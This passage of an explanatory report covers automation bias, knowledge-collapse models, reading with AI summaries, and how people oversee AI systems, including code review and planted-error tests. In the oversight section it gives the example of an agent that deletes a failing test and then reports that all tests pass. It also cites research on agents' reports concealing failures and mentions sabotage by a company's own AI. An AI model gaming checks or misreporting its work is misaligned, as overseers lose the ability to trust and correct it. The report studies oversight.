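The difference between 8% and 15% isn't all due to the summaries, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others. Someone who only wants to know how long to boil an egg also doesn't need to open a source. Still, a 1% click rate means most people will never find out whether a summary was faithful. The people in Wang and colleagues' experiment corrected their first impressions because the researchers showed them the reviews.

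### What gets people to check

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer makes them defer to it less, but it also makes them ignore good advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to cut carbohydrates from meals by replacing ingredients, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's advice and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People liked the most effective versions least, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy thinking hard.

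Later tests have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite a diabetes prediction test in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have become attached to their own first answer instead of the AI's.

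For readers, deciding first would mean reading the judgment and writing down what the court decided before opening the summary. The order effects in the product experiment suggest that this would weaken the summary's influence. It would also eliminate most of the summary's time savings. A law firm could reasonably ask for this on the five cases that matter most to a dispute, but not on all forty.

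Accountability reduces errors in some conditions. When Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator in 1998, telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who already felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer mistakes, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that would have confirmed the machine's message, when there hadn't been any. A lawyer's sincere memory of checking a citation may be just as unreliable.

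In a later experiment by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, accountability did reduce automation bias among students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This matters for proposals to make lawyers certify that they have read every authority they cite. Juniors may sign without reading carefully if their firm rewards them for speed.

Another option is to let people see the machine fail during training. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants on a simulated process plant whose diagnostic aid occasionally gave wrong advice. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only seen it work, though still not thoroughly enough. Warning people is apparently less effective than letting them experience its errors. A law school could do the same with practice summaries that contain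 a few planted errors. The errors should stay in training, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system that was deliberately made to fail more often in real use.

Links to sources help least. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people take the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In one experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations raised people's trust in an AI's answer even when they were random, though trust fell among people who checked them. Links therefore help the few who open them and may reassure everyone else without good reason. Showing the relevant passage next to each claim would spare readers the click. The legal experiment with AI highlighting is encouraging, but it didn't test whether readers caught errors.

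None of these measures would restore a lost skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off for that purpose, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without the AI. The results for pilots make this a sensible recommendation, but nobody seems to have tested how much practice a reader would need.

### From gauges to texts

The findings on complacency probably apply to reading, since the conditions that produce it are common in offices: a tool that usually works, other tasks to do and little time. But the limit on how long people can watch a quiet display matters less for reading. A gauge may show a fault for only a few seconds, but someone reading a written judgment can stop, come back the next day and look up the exact sentence.

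Readers are also less likely to find out about a tool's mistakes. People will eventually notice an engine that the automation failed to protect, and many missed growths, but they may never discover a misread legal case if the other side doesn't notice the error either. Readers therefore judge an AI tool by the errors they happen to catch. If they check less, they catch fewer errors and the tool seems more reliable, which gives them a reason to check even less.

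Errors in reading are also harder to define than errors in medical diagnosis. A pathologist can check a diagnosis by examining the growth under a microscope, but two good lawyers can disagree about what a statute means. A reader who accepts an AI's interpretation over their own first thoughts may be showing automation bias or may have been persuaded by a better argument. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors that the text plainly contradicts, but that tests only the easier part of close reading.

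The evidence on lost skill is the least certain to apply to close reading. A doctor either does a colonoscopy or doesn't, but a lawyer who has AI read cases still reads contracts, letters and emails all day. Some of that is close reading and may help maintain the skill. Much of it is skimming, which may do little to maintain it, just as routine flying on autopilot does little to maintain a pilot's ability to navigate without a map.

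## How individual loss could become a community's loss

A lawyer who reads a judgment closely helps other people as well as the client. If the lawyer reports a mistake in a headnote, everyone who uses it later gets the corrected version. Careful readers also write commentary, show juniors how to read closely, and argue for rival interpretations until a court has to choose between them. The judges in the Maine overtime case cited a law journal article on drafting manuals, so they benefited from someone else's reading.

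Clients rarely pay lawyers to correct errors that affect other people. A lawyer who delegates the reading saves an hour, but the harm from an uncorrected error falls on strangers, which economists call an externality. Delegating can therefore make sense for every lawyer and still leave the profession worse off.

Something like this has happened among programmers, who used to post problems and solutions on the public forum Stack Overflow and now often ask a chatbot. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites evidence that this switch has reduced activity on the forum. People also seem to read and contribute to Wikipedia less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Some of the lost forum posts may have repeated old questions, and losing those would matter little. But when a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat, other people can't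 find the solution.

### A model in which shared knowledge can vanish

Acemoglu and colleagues model this externality mathematically. In their model, people need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. General knowledge, such as how Maine courts read wage laws, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as what a particular dairy's drivers do all day, concerns one case. The two are complements, so the facts about the drivers are worthless to someone who has no idea how the law works.

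In each period:

1. People inherit the community's stock of general knowledge and decide how much effort to put into learning.
2. Their effort teaches them about their own case. It also produces a little general knowledge, which the community pools.
3. AI gives each person advice about their own case. The better the advice, the less they gain from their own effort.
4. The world changes, so some of the general knowledge goes out of date. Maine's rewritten exemption did this to commentary on the old one.

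In the simplest version, a person's payoff is the chance of getting the general part right times the chance of getting the specific part right, minus the effort. People ignore the benefit to others because one person's contribution is too small to affect their own payoff.

The stock of general knowledge follows this equation:

1 / *X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 / (*X*ₜ + *λE*ₜ) + Σ²

*X*ₜ is the stock in period *t*, measured as the precision of the community's best estimate (one divided by its variance). *E*ₜ is the sum of everyone's effort, *λ* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes.

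The stock of general knowledge can vanish only if people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives. If the elasticity of effort is below 4, better AI shrinks the stock but never eliminates it. If it is above 4, less general knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so people cut back sharply and the stock shrinks further. In that case, once AI accuracy passes a certain threshold, the stock falls to zero no matter how large it was at first.

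### A numerical example

Let Σ² be 0.1, so the stock can never exceed 10. The paper's rule for effort is complicated, so suppose instead that the community's contributions, *λE*, equal the cube of the stock divided by a number that rises with AI accuracy. (At low stocks, the paper's rule also follows a cube if the elasticity is 6.)

| AI | Contributions | Tipping point | Stable stock above it |
|---|---|---|---|
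| None | *X*³ / 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Fairly accurate | *X*³ / 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Very accurate | *X*³ / 32 | – | None; falls to 0 |

Without AI, a stock of 8 produces contributions of 512/16 = 32. The equation gives 1/40 + 0.1 = 0.125, which is 1/8, so the stock stays at 8. A community that starts below 2 contributes too little to keep up with change, and its stock shrinks toward zero. Fairly accurate AI lowers the stable stock to 6 and raises the tipping point to 4, so a smaller shock is enough to start a collapse.

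With very accurate AI, the stock falls from 8 to 7.1, then 6.4, then 6.0. After ten periods it is 3.9 and still falling. Most of this decline comes from people's responses to the shrinking stock. If contributions had halved from 32 to 16 and stayed there, the stock would have settled at about 7.

The change is also abrupt. Dividing the cube by 24 gives a stable stock of 6, but dividing it by 26 gives no stable stock. A community near the threshold might see only a modest decline before a small improvement in AI pushed it across.

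### Why better advice can leave people worse off

Suppose people without AI get the general part right 90% of the time and the specific part right 60% of the time. They get both right 54% of the time. With fairly good AI, the figures might become 85% and 80%, for a success rate of 68%. With excellent AI, they might eventually become 50% and 95%, which brings success down to 47.5%. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the effort people save.)

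Acemoglu and colleagues find that, under fairly mild conditions, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. Advice that is already good has little room to improve, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarce. People keep taking the advice because it still helps them, given the general knowledge they inherit.

The paper proposes that a regulator block AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently add noise to the advice. This is hard to imagine in practice, since the regulator would need to know the threshold of accuracy above which AI advice could cause a collapse. When a collapse is possible and the community is very large, the best level of accuracy in the model is at least 80% of that threshold. A regulator who aimed for this level but overestimated the threshold by a quarter could therefore cause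 the collapse.

Pooling knowledge is a more attractive remedy. In the model, a larger community that shares what it learns has more general knowledge, which also makes each person's effort more rewarding. For lawyers, pooling could include free access to judgments and public records of corrected errors. But it has diminishing returns. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in size raises the accuracy threshold by the same amount.

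AI could do some of the pooling itself. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that train on people's beliefs and feed the results back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

The models contain no data, so they are not evidence that a collapse is happening. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes another model, in which people choose between making an effort themselves and using AI that becomes less beneficial the more it is used. In that model, too, welfare can fall below its pre-AI level. This makes the logic seem less dependent on one set of equations, but the size of any effect remains unknown.

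### Applying the model to reading

The stock in the model is knowledge about the world, and interpretive skill is something a person can do. Using the model for reading requires several further assumptions:

- **Reading leaves something behind for others.** A published case comment does. A confidential memo to a client mostly doesn't, so the profession may lose little when AI writes it.
- **Newcomers can inherit the stock.** People in the model start with everything the community knows. Nobody inherits the ability to read a statute, however good the library is. Pooling should therefore protect a skill less well than it protects knowledge.
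- **The stock wears out.** General knowledge goes out of date in the model because the world changes. A community loses skill mainly because people retire or stop practising, which may happen faster or slower.
- **Advice is useless without general knowledge.** This seems too strong. A driver who asks whether Maine law entitles them to overtime can use a correct answer without being able to read the statute. If AI advice keeps some value on its own, welfare needn't fall to zero even when the skill is gone.
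- **Effort is very elastic.** With an elasticity above 4, a 10% fall in the reward for reading would cut the effort people put into it by more than a third.

No experiment in the earlier sections measured that last number. Professions also limit how far effort can fall. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language account of the model, describes learning as "sticky" where training is mandatory, so that AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it. Law and medicine require such training, but reading poetry for pleasure does not, so it may be more vulnerable.

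*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) rightly emphasises that collapse depends on these conditions. It also describes AI advice becoming less reliable as general knowledge shrinks, but its basic equations don't include this effect. They hold the AI's accuracy fixed, and people are worse off because they can no longer make use of good advice. If AI also got worse as people contributed less, the danger would be greater than in the model.

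### Would older experts prevent a collapse?

Everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that this leaves out the people who keep knowledge alive. Anthropologists have argued that humans evolved long lives partly because women past childbearing fed and taught the young. Robbins thinks senior experts play a similar role. They teach, correct and maintain standards because they care about their successors and reputations. On this view, AI that helps with individual cases gives them no reason to stop.

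Mathematically, this adds a constant to the community's contributions, and Robbins is right that it removes the trap at zero. The effect is large in the numerical example. With very accurate AI, the stock settles at about 4.8 if the extra contribution is 1 per period (about 3% of the original 32), and at about 1.1 if it is 0.1.

The paper contains a partial reply, which Robbins also cites. In one extension, AI generates new general knowledge without human effort, which adds the same kind of constant. The stock then never reaches zero, but it still falls as AI advice improves. Older experts could therefore prevent a complete collapse without preventing a long decline.

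Robbins treats the supply of older people who can teach close reading as a demographic constant. Every community has old people, but they can teach the skill only if they learned it when they were young. If today's novices never acquire it, that supply will disappear about a generation later. Robbins proposes creating senior jobs for evaluating and correcting AI output, which would support existing experts but not train new ones.

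### Losing the people who teach

Adding generations to a model can make the predicted outcome worse or better. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices do routine work for an expert and pick up that expert's tacit skill, which is hard to write down. The best experts each take on several novices, so the best methods spread.

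Suppose a superb lawyer and a good one each have five juniors. AI takes over some of the routine work, so each lawyer now needs only three. The other four juniors go to a mediocre lawyer who previously could not attract anyone. All ten juniors still have jobs, and total output is higher because three lawyers are producing instead of two. But the next generation has three superb lawyers instead of five, which leaves fewer to teach the generation after that.

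In Ide's model, the displaced juniors would pay to stay with the better lawyers, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skill they have yet to acquire. They can offer only their labour, which AI has just made less valuable. Skill then grows more slowly, but it doesn't collapse. If AI instead saves enough of the best experts' time that they supervise more juniors in total, skill spreads faster.

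Direct evidence is scarce, as Ide acknowledges. Several studies suggest that employment has been weaker for junior workers in occupations more exposed to AI, but they don't track who those workers later learned from. The evidence that graduates are moving to less prestigious firms is only anecdotal. Law firms' worries about junior training fit the model, but they would also fit an ordinary hiring slump.

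Experts also stop teaching for reasons other than AI. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer suggests that training has already broken down in British skilled trades, because employers have less reason to train workers who can take their skills elsewhere. Fetzer offers no data, but law firms face the same problem when they train associates who may leave.

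### When people can look for unusual knowledge

A community could also keep plenty of knowledge but lose its variety. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) simulates people choosing between the full range of knowledge and cheaper AI that offers mostly what is typical. The simulation builds public knowledge from the 100 most recent contributions, so unusual ideas drop out if nobody has looked for them lately. When AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs in the simulation end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

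People in this model can notice that unusual knowledge is valuable and pay extra to find it, and if enough of them do, knowledge doesn't collapse. People in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can't make that choice because they control only how hard they work. But in both models, people contribute to public knowledge as a side effect of private decisions, so they still look for less knowledge than would be best for everyone.

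The way out that Peterson describes depends on people knowing there is something worth finding. Someone who has read only a summary saying that a missing comma decided the Maine overtime case has no reason to wonder about the missing "or". The losing side in a court case has a strong incentive to look anyway, but few people have a similar reason to look for a neglected reading of a poem.

The 2.3 figure depends on the settings Peterson chose, including the assumption that AI offers a narrower range than other sources. Peterson also points out that the worry is old. In the twelfth century, the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te argued that as books spread, people memorised and compared texts less, so errors were repeated. But books also gave people far more to read, and a community can lose one reading practice and still be better off overall.

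### Whether readers with AI come to read alike

Pooling many readers' interpretations protects a community less if the readers share the same mistakes. The stock equation adds up readers' contributions, which is reasonable if they make mistakes independently. If the errors of any two readers have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 readings is only about as good as averaging two independent ones. For example, a law firm might be too confident in its reading of a clause because five associates agree on it, when all five asked the same chatbot.

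Language models tend to pick out the same things as each other. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared sentences that people had highlighted in 120 web documents for their own purposes with sentences that 18 models ranked as most important. When each reader or model picked 14 sentences from a typical document, two readers had about 4.1 in common, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because readers and models all favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. After the researchers adjusted for this, the two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more.

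Those two models agreed unusually closely. The median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and the smallest models agreed no more than readers did. Part of the gap probably comes from the task, because the models all had the same instruction, whereas one reader may have highlighted a joke and another a statistic. Still, if many people read summaries by leading models, they will probably see a more uniform selection than they would have made themselves.

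This doesn't show that their interpretations become more alike, though the poetry experiment comes closer. Zhi and colleagues compared the wording of people's answers with the AI interpretation on the page. Besides the 15% of answers that matched it completely, another 25% of those written with one interpretation shared more than 57% of their words with it. Most people who wrote closely overlapping answers had not copied and pasted anything. One reader chose the phrase "dangerous banks" from Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", as the AI had, and reworded the AI's explanation of it. Another borrowed only the AI's format and wrote about "every scruple" instead.

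Staying close to the AI's wording barely improved interpretation scores unless people copied everything. Answers with high overlap averaged 2.38, against 2.30 for those with low overlap. A community would therefore lose some variety for almost no gain in quality. But the researchers compared readers' answers only with the AI's, not with one another, and people writing about the same short poem share many words anyway.

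There is more evidence from writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who used AI each had more ideas, but their ideas were more alike as a group. The gardening advice from people who had read AI summaries was also more alike. The narrowing of topics in AI-based science may be related, though it mostly involved older kinds of AI.

The best evidence against a general loss of variety comes from programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 public submissions, made between 2019 and mid-2026, to 285 contests on Kaggle, where people compete to solve data problems. After ChatGPT's release, the wording of the code grew more alike, but the overall approaches did not. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a random seed (an arbitrary starting number) used 42, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the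 Galaxy*, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge in the same way.

The null result has a possible exception, because contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches on one of two measures, though the link was about half as strong as for wording. Contestants also win by doing something different, an incentive that students writing about a set poem mostly lack.

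Burtch suggests that people's work becomes more alike only in the parts they leave to the AI. A programmer, for example, may specify the algorithm and leave the seed to the assistant. Similarly, a reader who asks a chatbot to tidy up their own interpretation leaves it only the wording, but one who asks what the poem means leaves it the interpretation too. If Burtch is right, interpretations should converge among readers who ask for the meaning but not among those who ask only for help with the wording. Zhi and colleagues have published their data, so someone could start by checking whether readers who saw the AI's interpretation chose the same phrases as one another more often than readers who worked alone did.

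## What this means for people who oversee AI systems

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system's work and have the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Some oversight is watching, such as supervising a self-driving car, but a lot of it is reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient and a compliance officer uses patient reports to decide whether the system needs retraining.

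AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, give overseers even more to read. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer may have to follow an agent's written reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools, its instructions to those tools, and its exchanges with other parts of the system.

An agent's report summarizes the log of what it did. Suppose an agent reports that a program now passes all its tests, but the log shows that it deleted the one test that failed. An overseer who reads only the report will approve the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports did conceal failures. An overseer who opens the log still has to find the deletion among thousands of harmless lines and recognize that it matters.

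### How AI companies review AI-written code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but there is still far more code to review.

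*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar statements from OpenAI (80% of code) and Google (75% of new code). Google adds that its engineers approve the AI's code, but an engineer can approve code without reading it closely.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Human review had missed all of those bugs, so the test shows that Claude can add to human review, but not that it could replace it.

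Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a version of this reviewer for customers, calls code review a "bottleneck" and reports that many changes at customers' companies get only a skim. At Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool. That is probably good for the code, but the tool can write those comments, so the increase doesn't show whether engineers are reading more or less of the code.

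Some staff say they read very little. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Remarks like this can't show how common the habit is, so Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of it in 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI use, with the nine months to June 2026:

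- Regular contributors' output of code rose by 183% at the median.
- People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.
- Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate on changes made with AI, and to 46% on the rest.
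- For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes, the share that anyone reviewed fell from about half to under 30%.

If output nearly tripled and comments per line fell by more than half, reviewers are making roughly as many comments as before, spread over much more code. This is a rough calculation because the two figures cover somewhat different groups. Fewer comments per line could mean less careful reading, but it could also mean that AI writes longer code with less to discuss in each line, or that automated tools now catch what people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as only suggestive.

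### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about process plants to AI agents, arguing that agents take over the work that kept people skilled and leave them approving step after step until they stop paying close attention.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't offer measurements of it. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. Tired overseers tend to approve confident plans that are easy to skim, so training may produce more such plans, which would encourage overseers to read even less.

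Mitchell and colleagues have better evidence about attention than about ability. They cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who takes these shortcuts may still be able to find a bug when they look for one. The evidence for lost ability comes from research into other kinds of automation, people's own accounts, and the brain-activity study of essay writers, which was too small to support much.

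The claim also treats delegating to an agent and overseeing it as one activity, though they probably have different effects. People who delegate a task lose practice at it, but overseeing the agent properly involves comparing its report with the log and questioning what doesn't fit, which is close reading. A lawyer who checks every AI summary against the judgment might get more practice than before. The evidence therefore better fits the narrower claim that people who approve an agent's work without reading it closely are not practising the skill they would need to catch its mistakes.

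One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to keep up with. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. To find out whether they can, researchers would have to spend months following people who oversee agents and test them without AI, and nobody seems to have done this.

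### Measuring people and checkers on the same scale

Gan and Gan ask how much skill people need to keep in case the automated checker they normally use stops working. They call this skill "verification capacity", the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the checker.

Measuring it takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. The hit rate alone is useless, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. The standard measure combines the two:

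*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. If a reviewer comparing AI summaries with their sources catches 50% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, the reviewer's *d*′ is *z*(50%) − *z*(5%) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Someone who flags everything, or flags at random, has a *d*′ of 0.

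If a reviewer and a checker provide independent evidence, their squared scores add up:

*d*′² of the pair = *d*′² of the reviewer alone + *d*′² of the checker alone

The squares add because independent measurements combine by adding their precision, and *d*′ grows with the square root of precision. The reviewer above has a *d*′² of 2.71. In Gan and Gan's example, people without special training could manage 0.25 of that 2.71, and training and practice maintain the other 2.46. Adding a checker with a *d*′² of 6.25 brings the total to 8.96 and *d*′ to 2.99. At the same false-alarm rate, the pair catches 91.1% of errors.

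### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Skill is worth less to an organisation when its checker is good, because fewer errors are left for people to catch. The table below applies the formula to a training course that raises the same reviewer's *d*′² by 1, with false alarms fixed at 5%.

| *d*′² of the checker | Errors caught before the course | Errors caught after it | Gain (percentage points) |
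|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50.0% | 61.1% | 11.1 |
| 2.25 | 72.0% | 78.7% | 6.7 |
| 6.25 | 91.1% | 93.5% | 2.3 |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

A manager with the best checker would see almost no benefit from the course unless the checker failed.

Gan and Gan simulated organisations that weigh the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors, including those missed while the checker is down. The table shows the results when the checker fails after working for a long time.

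| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill kept (*d*′² above untrained people) | Errors caught with checker | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

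With the best checker, the organisation catches nearly every error while the checker works, but only about one in five when it first fails. People with no special training would catch about one in eight. The organisation then starts training, and after ten periods it has almost caught up with the others.

These results come from a model, not a real organisation, and Gan and Gan chose its inputs for illustration. In the model, people lose 15% of their skill each period. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period and is out of action a fifth of the time overall. If the checker failed less often, the organisation would have even less reason to maintain skill, but the lack of skill would also matter less often.

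In the model, skill declines without anyone being careless. The managers know that skill fades, the organisation bears all the harm from its mistakes, and letting skill decline is the cheapest policy. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more, at 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a missed error. A firm summarising old leases could accept it, but a company that has to catch sabotage by its own AI probably couldn't, since the sabotage might come during an interruption.

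The main assumption is that people and checkers substitute for each other. Gan and Gan prove that this holds in their model when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, or when the checker would catch at least half of the errors with almost no human skill. But they accept that some tools make expertise more valuable. If a checker only flags a doubtful reading of a statute and a lawyer has to decide whether that reading is wrong, a better checker might give the firm more reason to keep good readers.

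### Working out the reserve

An organisation might plan to start retraining its staff when the checker fails. Gan and Gan show why that can be too late. Say that the organisation needs a skill level of 1 at all times, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. If the organisation starts with a skill level of *S*, it has these levels for the four decisions it must make in the meantime:

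*S*, 0.9*S*, 0.81*S*, 0.729*S*

The last of these must be at least 1, so *S* must be at least 1/0.729 = 1.372. An organisation that started with exactly 1 would meet its requirement for the first decision and miss it for the next three.

In general, the starting reserve is the required level divided repeatedly by the survival rate (here 0.9), once for each period of waiting after the first decision. If training took 12 periods to help, the reserve would have to be about 3.2. It could be smaller if some training were already under way, if checking by hand during the interruption kept people in practice, or if the interruption ended early.

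The reserve is in units of *d*′², so 1.372 doesn't mean 37% more staff. If reviewers must always catch at least half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, they would have to start out catching about 60%.

The arithmetic holds whatever causes skill to fade, but the 10% loss per period is hypothetical, and Gan and Gan don't say whether a period is a week or a year. Nobody has measured either the rate of loss or the time to retrain for close reading. Until someone does, a law firm can use the formula to identify what it needs to find out, but not to set a training budget.

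### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems mainly in Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding what they can and can't do, interpreting their output correctly, staying alert to automation bias, and overriding or stopping them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

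Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. It also does not explain how an organisation should verify that its overseers could cope if an automated checker were unavailable. An overseer who was competent when appointed could therefore lose the skill without anyone breaking a specific rule.

How regulators test compliance will matter a great deal. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two approaches. With a checklist, an organisation confirms that its overseers have had training, know that they may trust the AI too much and have a stop button. The alternative is to test overseers by having them monitor a system for a set time and counting how many of its errors they catch and correct.

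The checklist is cheaper but measures very little. Since training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias, an overseer could complete every item and still approve a bad summary. The second approach measures what the law is meant to achieve, though someone would have to decide how many missed errors are too many.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives organisations more time to prepare and regulators time to try out practical tests, but for now these duties don't oblige anyone to show that their overseers can catch errors.

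### Required practice

Some professions already have rules to keep rarely used skills alive. Gan and Gan describe two American examples:

- An airline pilot needs at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.
- A licensed reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. One who falls short must do 40 hours of the job under supervision before returning. All operators also take a yearly operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

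The reactor rules are a better model for people who oversee AI, because they combine practice with a test and include rare events. The pilots' rule counts takeoffs and landings, but pilots in the simulator study had more trouble with navigation and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, a firm that required lawyers to read ten judgments a quarter without AI might choose easy ones, which would give the lawyers little practice at the kind of reading that catches errors.

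Encouraging people to practice a skill achieves little that anyone can verify unless someone records how often they do it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so.

### Tests with planted errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether overseers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known errors into an agent's output and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Gan and Gan suggest taking AI-written research that someone has already verified and adding mistakes such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test. A law firm could plant the false claim that a missing comma decided the Maine overtime case.

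Such tests can also distinguish lost skill from automation bias. The reviewer works through some cases alone, the checker does the same, and then they work together. If the reviewer scores a *d*′² of 2.71 alone and the checker 6.25, the pair should reach 8.96 and catch about 91% of errors. If they catch only 82%, which corresponds to 6.5, the reviewer has added almost nothing. Either the two notice the same errors or the reviewer is deferring to the checker, and more reading practice might not help. If the reviewer's score without the checker has dropped since last year, practice is a more promising remedy. (The sum is exact only if the checker gives a graded score instead of a simple pass or fail.)

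With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of *d*′² is about 0.8 for the reviewer in this example. That is precise enough to distinguish someone who catches half of the errors from someone who catches 90%, but not to detect the 0.37 that the reviewer would lose in one period without practice. Closely comparing 200 summaries with their sources would also take a reviewer weeks, so organisations would probably have to pool results across people.

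Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure can stop being useful once people try to score well on it. For example, reviewers who know that most planted errors are false quotations will look for false quotations.

### Minimum understanding and comprehension audits

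Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that anyone responsible for overseeing AI should have a minimum level of understanding. They argue that a person below that level can still click "approve" but can't really oversee anything. Without the AI's help, an overseer must be able to find errors in plausible-looking output, work out the reasoning behind the output when something goes wrong, and recognise when a case needs to go to someone else. Strength in one of these skills does not make up for weakness in another.

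Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often fails abruptly once understanding falls below this minimum, but they don't give a number for it or any data to show that it exists. Gan and Gan's model suggests another explanation for sudden failures. In the model, people gradually catch fewer errors as their skill declines, and the sudden drop comes when the checker that was hiding the decline stops working.

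If that is right, there is no natural threshold, so each organisation has to choose one based on how many missed errors and false alarms it can tolerate. In Gan and Gan's example, catching 90% of errors without the checker takes 3.4 times the skill that the intermediate organisation keeps. If the organisation can accept false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, it needs about half that much skill.

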